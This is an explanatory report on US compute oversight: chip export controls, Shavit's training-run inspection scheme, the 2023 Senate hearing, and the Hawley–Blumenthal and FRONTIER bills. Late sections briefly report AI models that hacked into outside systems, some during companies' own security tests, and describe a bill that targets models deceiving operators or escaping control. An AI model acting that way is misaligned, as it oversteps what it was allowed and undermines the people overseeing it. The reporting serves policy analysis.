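# Compute oversight proposals in the US Congress and their turn to export controls

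## Computing power, export controls and how a bill moves through Congress

Compute oversight means regulating artificial intelligence through compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and the chips that supply it. Since 2023, members of the US Congress have introduced two types of compute oversight bill. The domestic bills, which stalled, would make AI developers, cloud companies or data centers inside the United States report their largest projects, submit to testing or hold a license. The export bills would tighten the rules on sending American chips abroad, above all to China. These bills advanced, and in early December 2026 their supporters were trying to get three of them into the annual defense bill.

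### Why chips are a point of control

Developers build an AI model from data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. The model learns from the data in a training run, one long computation that can use tens of thousands of specialized chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that compute is the easiest of the three for a government to control, because officials can detect it, measure it and withhold it. Ansari (2026) gave the same three reasons in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

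Data and algorithms are information, so anyone with a copy can make another. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. But a chip sits in one building. Two customers cannot use the same processing time, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off by disconnecting the chip from the network.

Large collections of chips are also easy to notice. Sastry and colleagues gave the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s, a data-center chip from the American company Nvidia. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Computing power is also easier to measure than a research team's talent, because a regulator can count the chips and look up their speed.

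The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on a type of lithography machine that only the Dutch company ASML builds. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-center graphics chips, the kind most AI developers use. A government with influence over these few firms can therefore affect the world's supply of advanced AI chips.

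Governments usually regulate products where people use them, and they could regulate AI the same way. Sastry and colleagues expect such rules but think the rules alone cannot prevent the gravest harms. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so someone who steals or downloads a copy can run it where inspectors wouldn't think to look. Training is a large enough project for them to detect.

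Compute is still an imperfect means of overseeing AI. A satellite photograph may show a data center but not what its computers are doing, and most large data centers do plenty of work unrelated to AI. Sastry and colleagues also conceded that better algorithms get more out of each chip, that developers may learn to spread training across many sites, and that some small specialized models could be dangerous on very little compute. Ansari objects that the American and European rules that use compute thresholds relied on figures from the developers, with no independent technical means of checking them.

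### The arithmetic of a training run

Engineers measure a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of the run is the total it takes. The total depends on how large the model is and how much data it learns from, but an outsider can estimate it from the hardware:

total FLOP = number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds of training

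Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so their useful output is lower than their peak speed. If an H100-class chip delivers about 4 × 10^14 (400 trillion) useful FLOP per second, a developer would need about 29,000 of them to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A federal reporting duty applied at that size between 2023 and 2025.

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so each chip performs 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would therefore take **roughly 29,000 chips**. At 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, they would draw about 37 megawatts, again excluding cooling.

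With twice as many chips, the run would take 50 days, and with half as many it would take 200. If each chip performs only 3 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, finishing in 100 days takes about 39,000 chips. The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the computation in this run. At the original speed, 2,900 chips would reach that threshold in 100 days.

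A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated, and one that covers no developers when lawmakers write it may cover every serious developer a few years later. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Chips improved much more slowly, with performance per dollar doubling about every two years. Most of the growth came from companies buying more chips.

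### Export controls and the chip rules

An export control is a rule that requires government permission to send certain goods or technology to certain places or buyers. The main American statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorizes the government to list controlled items, require licenses for them and prohibit unauthorized shipments. It also covers goods that a buyer abroad re-exports to another foreign country or passes to someone else within the same country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules and decides on license applications.

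Most federal agencies must publish a draft rule and take comments before adopting it, but the 2018 act exempts export controls from that requirement. BIS can therefore tighten controls quickly, and a later administration can loosen them just as quickly.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, computers containing those chips, and equipment for manufacturing semiconductors (BIS, 2023). The chip controls applied to exports to China and Macau, and only to chips that were both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia legally avoided the controls by designing chips for the Chinese market that stayed below the limit on data exchange. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange test and rewriting the remaining criteria, according to CSET, a research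 center at Georgetown University.

The measure that now decides whether a chip is on the list is its "total processing performance". The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Manufacturers' data sheets generally include this doubling already, so the score can usually be calculated by multiplying the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length. The strictest category begins at 4,800, which a chip reaches by performing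 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

At 400 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the H100-class chip from the training example would score 400 × 16 = 6,400, well over the threshold. Its official score is higher because BIS uses the chip's theoretical peak speed, while the 400 trillion figure accounts for time the chip spends waiting.

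To keep buyers from getting around the limit with a larger number of weaker chips, BIS added a second test. It covers data-center chips that score at least 1,600 and have at least 5.92 points per square millimeter of advanced circuitry. A chip that scores 4,700 would need nearly 800 square millimeters of that circuitry to stay out of the strictest category, and it would still fall into a less strict one. Chips for gaming computers face looser rules.

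A place on the list does not by itself stop a sale. What happens next depends on where the chip is going and who is buying it. CSET worked through the possibilities for the H100 under the 2023 rules:

| Buyer of an H100 | Likely outcome in 2023 |
|---|---|
| A customer in China | License needed, probably refused |
| A subsidiary of Alibaba (Chinese) in Saudi Arabia | License needed, probably refused |
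| A subsidiary of OVHcloud (French) in Saudi Arabia | License needed, probably granted |
| A subsidiary of Tencent (Chinese) in Germany | License needed, decided case by case |

A German company buying the same chip for use in Germany needed no license at all.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has since changed these rules more than once, and in January 2026 it relaxed them for China. Until then, officials reviewed applications to send advanced chips there under a "presumption of denial", which means that they refuse unless they find a strong reason not to. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of applications for the Nvidia H200 (a newer chip than the H100) and less advanced chips. The conditions include testing by an independent American laboratory and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the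 number of units that American customers receive.

In November BIS instead extended the license requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. It did so because of the risk that chips would be diverted from those countries. American-owned buyers there are exempt if the exporter files reports.

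### What sets off each kind of rule

A compute threshold applies because of what somebody does with chips. An export control applies because of the chip, its destination and its buyer.

If a developer installs the 29,000 chips in Texas and trains one model on them for 100 days, the run reaches 10^26 FLOP and a duty with that threshold applies. The developer needs no export license, however dangerous the model may be. Nvidia does need a license to ship the same chips to a warehouse in Shanghai, even if nobody ever plugs them in. If the developer spends the year running a chatbot on the chips in Texas and trains nothing, neither rule applies.

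The November 2026 rule goes a little way toward regulating use, because it also requires licenses for chips going to data centers that supply "significant" compute to Chinese-owned companies. That condition depends on who the customer is, not on the size of any training run.

Officials depend on developers to report training runs that cross a compute threshold. Under export controls, they know what the seller shipped and to whom, but as Ansari points out, the controls include no way to confirm where a chip went afterwards.

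### How a bill moves

A bill must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate in identical form before the president signs or vetoes it. Most bills never get that far. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), the first obstacle is a committee. Each chamber refers a new bill to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. The committee's chair chooses which bills get a hearing or a vote, and can decline to schedule either for a bill the chair dislikes.

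Export controls belong to the Banking Committee in the Senate and the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House. Bills to regulate AI developers at home normally go to other committees, usually the Commerce Committee in the Senate, so the two kinds of proposal face different chairs.

If the committee takes up a bill, its members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the result to the full chamber. House leaders decide what reaches the floor. The House passes most bills by a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. Other bills are considered under special terms and need only a simple majority. Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 senators and a single objection can block the shortcut of unanimous consent.

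Supporters often introduce the same proposal in both chambers at once, as companion bills, so that each can advance without waiting for the other. A bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. After that, its sponsors must reintroduce it, with a new number and a new referral. The current Congress ends in the first days of January 2027.

This is why so many sponsors want a place in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets defense policy. Wilson (2025), in *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, counted the version President Trump signed on December 18, 2025 as the 65th in a row. A proposal inside the NDAA needs no separate floor vote, and a president who objects to it has to veto the whole bill. The bill also has room for many proposals. The fiscal 2025 version ran to 794 pages of policy provisions and spending authorizations,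 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Export Control Reform Act became law this way, as part of the defense bill for fiscal 2019.

The bill for fiscal 2027 has had more trouble passing than most. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, with a bill on voter eligibility attached. In the Senate that month, a motion to begin work on the chamber's own version won a vote of 50 to 46 but failed because it needed 60 votes.

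The Armed Services Committees lead on the defense bill, but when a provision falls under another committee's jurisdiction, that committee's chair also has influence. For chip exports in the Senate, that chair is Tim Scott of South Carolina. Scott signaled support for the chip bills for the first time on December 3, 2026, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). This Congress has a month left, so a chip bill that isn't included in the defense bill will very probably have to start over in committee.

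## What researchers asked for: tracking chips and licensing large training runs

Governments that set compute thresholds have had to trust developers to report their own training runs. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist at Harvard, worked out how inspectors could check those reports. He wanted a government to be able to tell whether a company had trained a forbidden model, even if the company tried to hide it, without seeing the company's data or the model itself. Other researchers soon proposed licenses for the riskiest AI work, and in July 2023 two professors presented versions of these ideas to a Senate subcommittee.

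### How inspectors could check a training run

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers spread its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, over many chips. In Shavit's scheme, each chip's built-in software interrupts the work at random moments, on average once every ten days, and saves a copy of the weights on that chip. It also computes a hash of the copy, a short code that serves as a fingerprint, and stores the hash where the owner can't alter it. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy.

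The developer keeps a full record of every training run: the settings, the data in the order the model received it, and complete copies of the weights from several points during the run. Repeating a run from the same starting point, with the same data and settings, produces nearly the same weights. Rerunning the training from a genuine record should therefore produce weights that match the piece the chip logged. Shavit thought it plausible that a developer would find it very hard to fake a record that did the same.

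Inspectors then choose chips at random. They check each chip's serial number to confirm that the company hasn't quietly sold it, and they read the stored hashes. They also look for physical damage, because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can eventually defeat its security features, but most ways of doing so leave marks that are very hard to hide. A company that doesn't want inspectors in its data center could send the servers to a neutral site.

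For each hash, the company has to produce the matching record. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the inspectors repeat only short stretches. They start from one saved copy of the weights, train on the data that the record lists next, and check whether the resulting weights are close to the next saved copy. The match won't be exact, because small hardware errors make even identical runs diverge. All of this happens on computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection, and the inspectors learn only the result.

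A confirmed record can be checked against many kinds of rules, the simplest of which concern total compute. A government could also check whether the training data included code for cyberattacks, or whether the finished model scores above an agreed level on a test of dangerous abilities.

None of this helps if the company owns chips that the inspectors don't know about. Shavit therefore wanted a directory of who owns every data-center AI chip, starting at the factory and updated whenever an owner resells or loses one. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips, so he expected governments to be able to count their output. An international group of governments would have to run the directory, since no single country could follow the whole supply chain.

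### How many chips they would need to inspect

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. They need to find one that took part in the forbidden run and logged a snapshot of it. For a run that lasts a year, Shavit's formula comes down to this:

chance that all *n* inspections miss = (1 − share of chips used × chance of a snapshot)^*n*

Suppose the legal limit is 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, and a company with 100,000 H100s secretly trains a model to twice that. Only the second half of the run provides evidence, because a snapshot from the first half could have come from a legal run. If the chips work at peak speed, the second half occupies about 4,030 of them for a year, or 4% of the company's stock. Each of these has a 95% chance of logging at least one snapshot in a given month. A single inspection therefore has about a 3.8% chance (0.0403 × 0.95) of finding evidence.

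**About 60 inspections a year** would give the government a 90% chance of catching the company. Real chips run below their peak speed, so the company would need more of them and would be easier to catch. Using fewer chips for longer would hardly help the company, because inspectors would have more chances to catch it before the run ended.

Limits that cover smaller runs would require many more inspections. With a limit near 10^25 FLOP, the same company would need about 770 inspections a year. With a limit at the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, it would need about 24,300, nearly a quarter of its chips.

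Shavit also estimated how many inspectors worldwide enforcement would need. He assumed a limit of about 10^25 FLOP and 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. About 232,000 chips would have to be checked each year, which would take 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

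### What the scheme leaves unsolved

Shavit's design left some problems open, and one of them could invalidate the arithmetic above. A chip's software has no straightforward way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. Until somebody solves this, owners must be able to exempt some of their chips, and inspectors can check only the rest. A company could train a forbidden model on the exempt chips. Shavit suggested that governments could press owners to submit a larger share of their chips for inspection over time.

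A company could also forge its training records. The method of repeating short stretches of training comes from earlier work on proving who trained a model, and other researchers had already found ways to defeat it. A company might also use more compute on the forgery than it used on the run. Shavit suggested making companies commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know which weights the chips will log. It isn't obvious how to do this when a model generates its training data during training, as in some forms of reinforcement learning, which developers rely on far more now than in 2023.

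Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of data-center chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to upgrade them or even find them. The scheme also deliberately excluded gaming computers. Shavit accepted that people could do serious harm with small models trained on ordinary hardware, but thought it unacceptable to police how individuals use their own computers.

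### Licenses, and three uses of compute

Inspectors also need a rule to enforce. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, considered one of the strictest, a license for work on the most capable models. A government could require the license before a company releases a model widely, much as it does in other high-risk industries, or before the company develops the model at all. The paper's main argument for the stricter version was that someone may steal or leak a model before its release, and a license required only for release would come too late.

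The researchers thought licensing made sense only for the highest-risk work, where evidence suggested large-scale harm was possible and other kinds of regulation seemed inadequate. They warned that requiring licenses for the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. If Congress had followed this advice exactly, it would have prepared a licensing law without yet applying it to anyone.

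Sastry and colleagues asked more generally what governments could do with their hold over compute. They described three uses:

- **Visibility** means knowing who is developing what. A duty to report large training runs provides it.
- **Allocation** means changing who gets compute, and so who can build advanced AI. Export controls do this when they keep chips from some buyers.
- **Enforcement** means making people follow the rules. A government might cut off a company that breaks them, or require chips that refuse to run unapproved work.

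Visibility, allocation and enforcement overlap in practice. A government that withholds chips from a rule breaker is using allocation to enforce the rule, and it needs visibility to know whether the chips stopped arriving. The domestic bills in Congress are mainly about visibility and enforcement, while the export bills are mainly about allocation, though a bill that requires exporters to check where their chips end up also adds visibility, at least abroad.

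The warning from Sastry and colleagues about small but dangerous models also applies to Shavit's scheme, under which inspectors can easily police the very largest training runs but barely police modest ones.

### The Senate hearing of July 25, 2023

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wanted to move from general principles to enforceable laws. He opened the hearing with a list of possible rules that included licenses for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, later published a framework that took up the licensing idea.

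Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, came closest of the witnesses to the research proposals. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he asked for registration of advanced AI systems trained with more than a specified amount of compute. He also suggested that governments monitor and possibly restrict large computing capabilities, advanced algorithms and sensitive data. He linked to Shavit's paper and to *Frontier AI Regulation*.

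Still, compute was a small part of what he asked for. He gave no figure for the threshold, and registration was one of twelve items, along with others such as ethics boards for AI laboratories and identity checks for social media accounts. He called for licenses in his spoken statement, but mentioned computing resources only as one of the things that make an AI system powerful.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said effective regulation requires licensing providers and registering "hardware resources, software systems, and possibly large-scale training runs" (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). He didn't think this had to be onerous, pointing out that restaurants in the United States fill in about ten kinds of permit, and about 50,000 new restaurants still open every year.

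Russell also proposed computers that run a program only after checking that it is safe, because governments can control chips far more easily than software. At first the check could be a digital signature from an approved software maker. Eventually each program would carry a mathematical proof that it is safe, which the hardware could verify quickly. He admitted that the switch would take a huge effort from governments, industry and users. His proposal goes well beyond Shavit's scheme, in which chips keep a record but don't block anything.

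Russell doubted that more data and computing power alone would produce AI with the full range of human abilities, and thought several conceptual breakthroughs were still missing. If he was right, training compute would be a less reliable sign of danger. That may be why he put "possibly" before his mention of large training runs, though he didn't say so.

The third witness was Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) treated the power of an AI system as roughly the product of how many chips its developers used, how fast the chips were, and how good the algorithms were. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, his figures imply growth of roughly six- to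 twentyfold a year.

They also show how better algorithms would weaken a fixed compute threshold. If algorithms keep doubling in efficiency every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train this year will take an eighth as much, or 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, in three years. A developer could then build the same model and stay well below the threshold.

Amodei first recommended securing the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the chips themselves and the finished models on companies' servers. He then recommended mandatory safety tests, which he said might slow AI development substantially, but he didn't ask for a threshold. He argued that supply chain policies would give the United States "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies" without losing its lead.

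Hawley followed up on chips, asking Amodei where most of them were made and whether the United States should restrict components from China. Amodei said he didn't know much about that and was more worried about American products ending up in the wrong places. Hawley then turned to what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production. Russell said the United States would be "in a huge amount of trouble" if that happened tomorrow, and Hawley concluded that it should reduce its dependence on China wherever it could in the supply chain.

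Near the end, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things that Congress should do right away. Their answers, next to their main requests on other subjects, show how little weight compute carried that afternoon:

| Witness | Main requests apart from compute and chips | Answer to Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Licenses, independent audits, a treaty with a UN agency, research on defenses against rogue AI | Heavy investment in safety, on top of Russell's answer |
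| Russell | Licenses, a way to shut systems down, a right to know when one is talking to a machine | A federal AI agency, and removal of systems that break basic rules |
| Amodei | Safety tests during development and before release, money for research on testing | Testing and auditing |

No one at the hearing mentioned a compute threshold or a register of chips. The only long exchange about chips was about China and Taiwan. The senators already saw chips as a matter of national security, but nobody had explained to them how chips could help a regulator check on an American developer. This one hearing is not enough to explain the later history of the bills.

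### Proposals for home, abroad and exports

Anderljung and colleagues wrote about what a government could require of developers. Shavit designed his scheme both for a regulator checking companies at home and for countries checking each other under an agreement. He thought the international rules might matter most. Bengio also wanted both national and international regulation. National regulators would enforce minimum global standards, and commercial barriers would put pressure on countries that stayed out. Russell asked for an American agency and an international body to coordinate with it.

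Export controls were already part of this research. Shavit wrote a few months after the Commerce Department issued its first broad chip rules in October 2022, and he described his ownership directory as a natural extension of the tracking those rules already required. He also hoped inspections could make some of the restrictions unnecessary. If Chinese companies could prove they were using American chips only for agreed purposes, Washington might let them buy the chips again.

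Shavit saw verified rules on training as a possible way out of export controls, whereas Amodei wanted the United States to control the supply chain first so that it would have room to regulate its own companies strictly. Neither of them proposed export controls as a replacement for domestic oversight. If Congress passes the chip bills now before it without also passing the domestic standards that Amodei wanted supply chain control to make possible, that control will do little for safety at home.

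In early 2025, Anthropic supported stronger chip export controls, unlike Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. It also suggested agreements between governments to cover the biggest buyers.

### The research in 2025 and 2026

Some later proposals are far more ambitious than Shavit's. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments stop every training run above a set size, anywhere in the world. It would combine chips that shut down after a permitted number of operations, a worldwide register of chips, limits on production, and export controls. The regime would also bind the countries that make the chips.

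To keep compute thresholds from becoming outdated, they propose that a panel of experts regularly test what new models can do. If a model reached a known level of ability with less compute than earlier ones had needed, the panel could adjust the threshold. They don't use the tests in place of a compute threshold, because testers can miss dangers they haven't thought of. They concede that much of the hardware isn't ready, and they don't assume governments have the will to build the system.

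Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for overseeing AI compute to see what engineers could actually build. The most practical rely on information companies already have. Cloud providers' billing records, for example, show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Software can also recognize AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one set of experiments. But those experiments assumed cooperative customers, and no one has systematically tested the software against developers who disguise their work.

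Counting operations on the chip is further off. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its FLOP, but they were designed for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. One alternative would spread 10,000 security circuits, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, across the chip. They would fit easily, taking up about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, but there is no working prototype.

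Ansari also puts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms. Shavit's inspectors would need a reliable proof of that kind to tell a genuine record from a forged one, and he left it as an open problem in 2023. But Ansari says the hardware doesn't have to be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. Shavit expected inspections to work the same way.

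Time may be the harder constraint. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that can meter their own use, and another four years to get enough of them into data centers. If the companies had started in 2026, the chips would come into wide use between about 2031 and 2034. The plan also depends on a few companies continuing to dominate advanced chipmaking, which Ansari warns could change over roughly the same period.

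## The Hawley–Blumenthal proposals to license and test advanced AI

About six weeks after the July 2023 hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law, with licenses for developers as its first item. The framework never became a bill. In 2025 they proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit their largest models to government testing and leave licensing for later. The Senate hasn't voted on it, and by the summer of 2026 members of the House had written a longer bill of their own.

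### The framework of September 2023

Under the framework, companies would have needed a license to develop "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, according to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). A new independent oversight body would have audited applicants. The senators also wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue, according to *Oversight of AI*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Congress would have made clear that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, doesn't protect AI companies.

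Much of this came from the July hearing, where witnesses had asked for licenses and independent audits. Bengio had tied registration to a compute threshold, but the senators proposed registration without one.

The framework left its most important term undefined, so a developer planning a model smaller than GPT-4 but better at biology couldn't have told whether it needed a license. CSET pointed out that the government would have to define its key terms before it could license anyone.

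The same page called for export controls, sanctions and other legal restrictions to keep AI technology from adversary nations, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). So in 2023 a Democratic and a Republican senator wanted one law to cover both rules for American developers and limits on exports.

Critics argued that licensing protects dominant companies. OpenAI or Google can afford lawyers and auditors, but a start-up may not be able to, and a group that gives its models away has no sales to pay for them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had added to this concern by asking the same subcommittee for a licensing agency in May 2023. Hawley himself told Altman at that hearing that agencies usually end up captured by the companies they regulate, and he suggested letting injured people sue instead.

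Supporters had two replies. Russell had argued in July that permits needn't be onerous, citing restaurants as an example. Others said that only the most capable models would need a license, so few small companies would have to apply. The second reply doesn't fit the senators' proposal, because its high-risk category did not depend on size. A small company selling facial recognition would have needed a license however little compute it used.

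Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). No licensing bill followed. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still described the framework as a proposal in an entry based on a copy from September 2024 (AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*).

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

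Hawley introduced the second attempt on September 29, 2025, with Blumenthal as cosponsor. This time they used compute to define who was covered. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) applies to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would take about 29,000 H100-class chips 100 days. A company counts as a developer as soon as it takes steps to start such a run.

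The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Every covered developer would have to take part and, on request, hand over its code, training data, model weights and details of how it trained the model. Testers would try to get past the model's safeguards using methods at least as good as those real attackers are likely to use. Some of the tests would be classified.

The testers would estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The very broad definition includes loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and attempts by a model to deceive its operators, as well as significant damage to civil liberties, competition and the labor market. Loss of control includes any behavior contrary to a system's instructions, which chatbots often exhibit in harmless ways.

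A developer that didn't comply could not release or sell its model, or give anyone outside the company access to it. The ban would also cover models that anyone can download. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no upper limit.

But the bill sets no standard that a model must meet before release. If testers found that a model gave a beginner real help in making a nerve agent, the department would report this to the developer and recommend ways to contain the danger. Unlike a licensing body, the department would have no power under the bill to stop the release. The developer could put the model on sale the next day, as long as it had taken part in the testing and handed over what the department asked for.

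The bill also doesn't specify how the department would find out which developers are covered. Developers don't have to register or announce a training run, so officials would depend on them to come forward. Shavit designed his inspections to solve this problem, which the senators left for later.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require the Energy Secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The plan must recommend licensing requirements, outline "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware, computing resources and cloud services, and propose ways to keep the rules effective as algorithms improve. The main ideas from the 2023 research are therefore all in the bill, but only as parts of this plan, and Congress would need to pass another law before any of them took effect.

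The department would also have to develop options, including nationalization, for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work on its own for long stretches, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The threshold would be hard to change. The Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a law approving it. If algorithms keep improving as fast as Amodei estimated in 2023, dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and the Secretary could not change it alone.

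### A year in committee

FedScoop noted at the time that the bill came out as President Trump was moving away from the previous administration's safety-centered policy. An early critic in Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out that the bill provides no new money. He called it a de facto regulatory scheme because developers would have to hand over information or pay a penalty, and he was certain it would grow into active regulation.

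The senators would be unlikely to dispute the second point, since they ask for a plan to do just that. The lack of money is a more serious problem. Testing the largest models takes scarce experts and a lot of computing, and the department would have to take both from its other work and start within 90 days.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. In June 2026, Legisletter's bill-tracking page *S. 2938* still listed that referral as the latest action.

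In September 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked into outside systems, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote. They warned, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the election, and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

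The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that Trump called "morally binding". It commits the companies to internal controls, oversight teams and outside auditors.

Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI the next day in a Homeland Security subcommittee he chairs. Blumenthal urged his colleagues to support the testing bill, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Hawley put more effort into a new bill, which would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He had suggested something similar to Altman three years earlier. The other Republicans mostly stayed closer to Trump's position, and Joni Ernst of Iowa said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China."

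One witness, Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of the AI testing group Apollo Research, wanted mandatory evaluations while companies are developing models and using them internally. His proposal drew attention to a weakness in the 2025 bill, though he didn't describe it that way. Some of the break-ins had happened during the companies' own security tests. A ban on releasing a model wouldn't have prevented those, because the bill counts a model as deployed only when someone outside the company gets access to it. The Energy Department could ask to test an unreleased model, but the bill doesn't say when it must.

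### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed domestic proposal of 2026 came from the House. It began in June as a draft called the Great American AI Act, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The 269-page draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The House Democrats' AI commission opposed it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

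On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the part about the most advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill but is clearer about what to count. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning in the total. If a company takes a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations and adds 4 × 10^25 of its own, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the act would apply, but the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not settle whether it would cover that model.

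Compute only decides who is covered at all. The heavier duties depend on money, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any amount | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent | Publish and follow a risk plan; hire an auditor every year; register with the government |
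| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Hire a government-licensed verifier to assess the company continuously |

This answers the complaint about incumbents better than anyone did in 2023, because the richest companies have the most expensive duties. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to license developers, while Obernolte and Trahan would license the organizations that check them.

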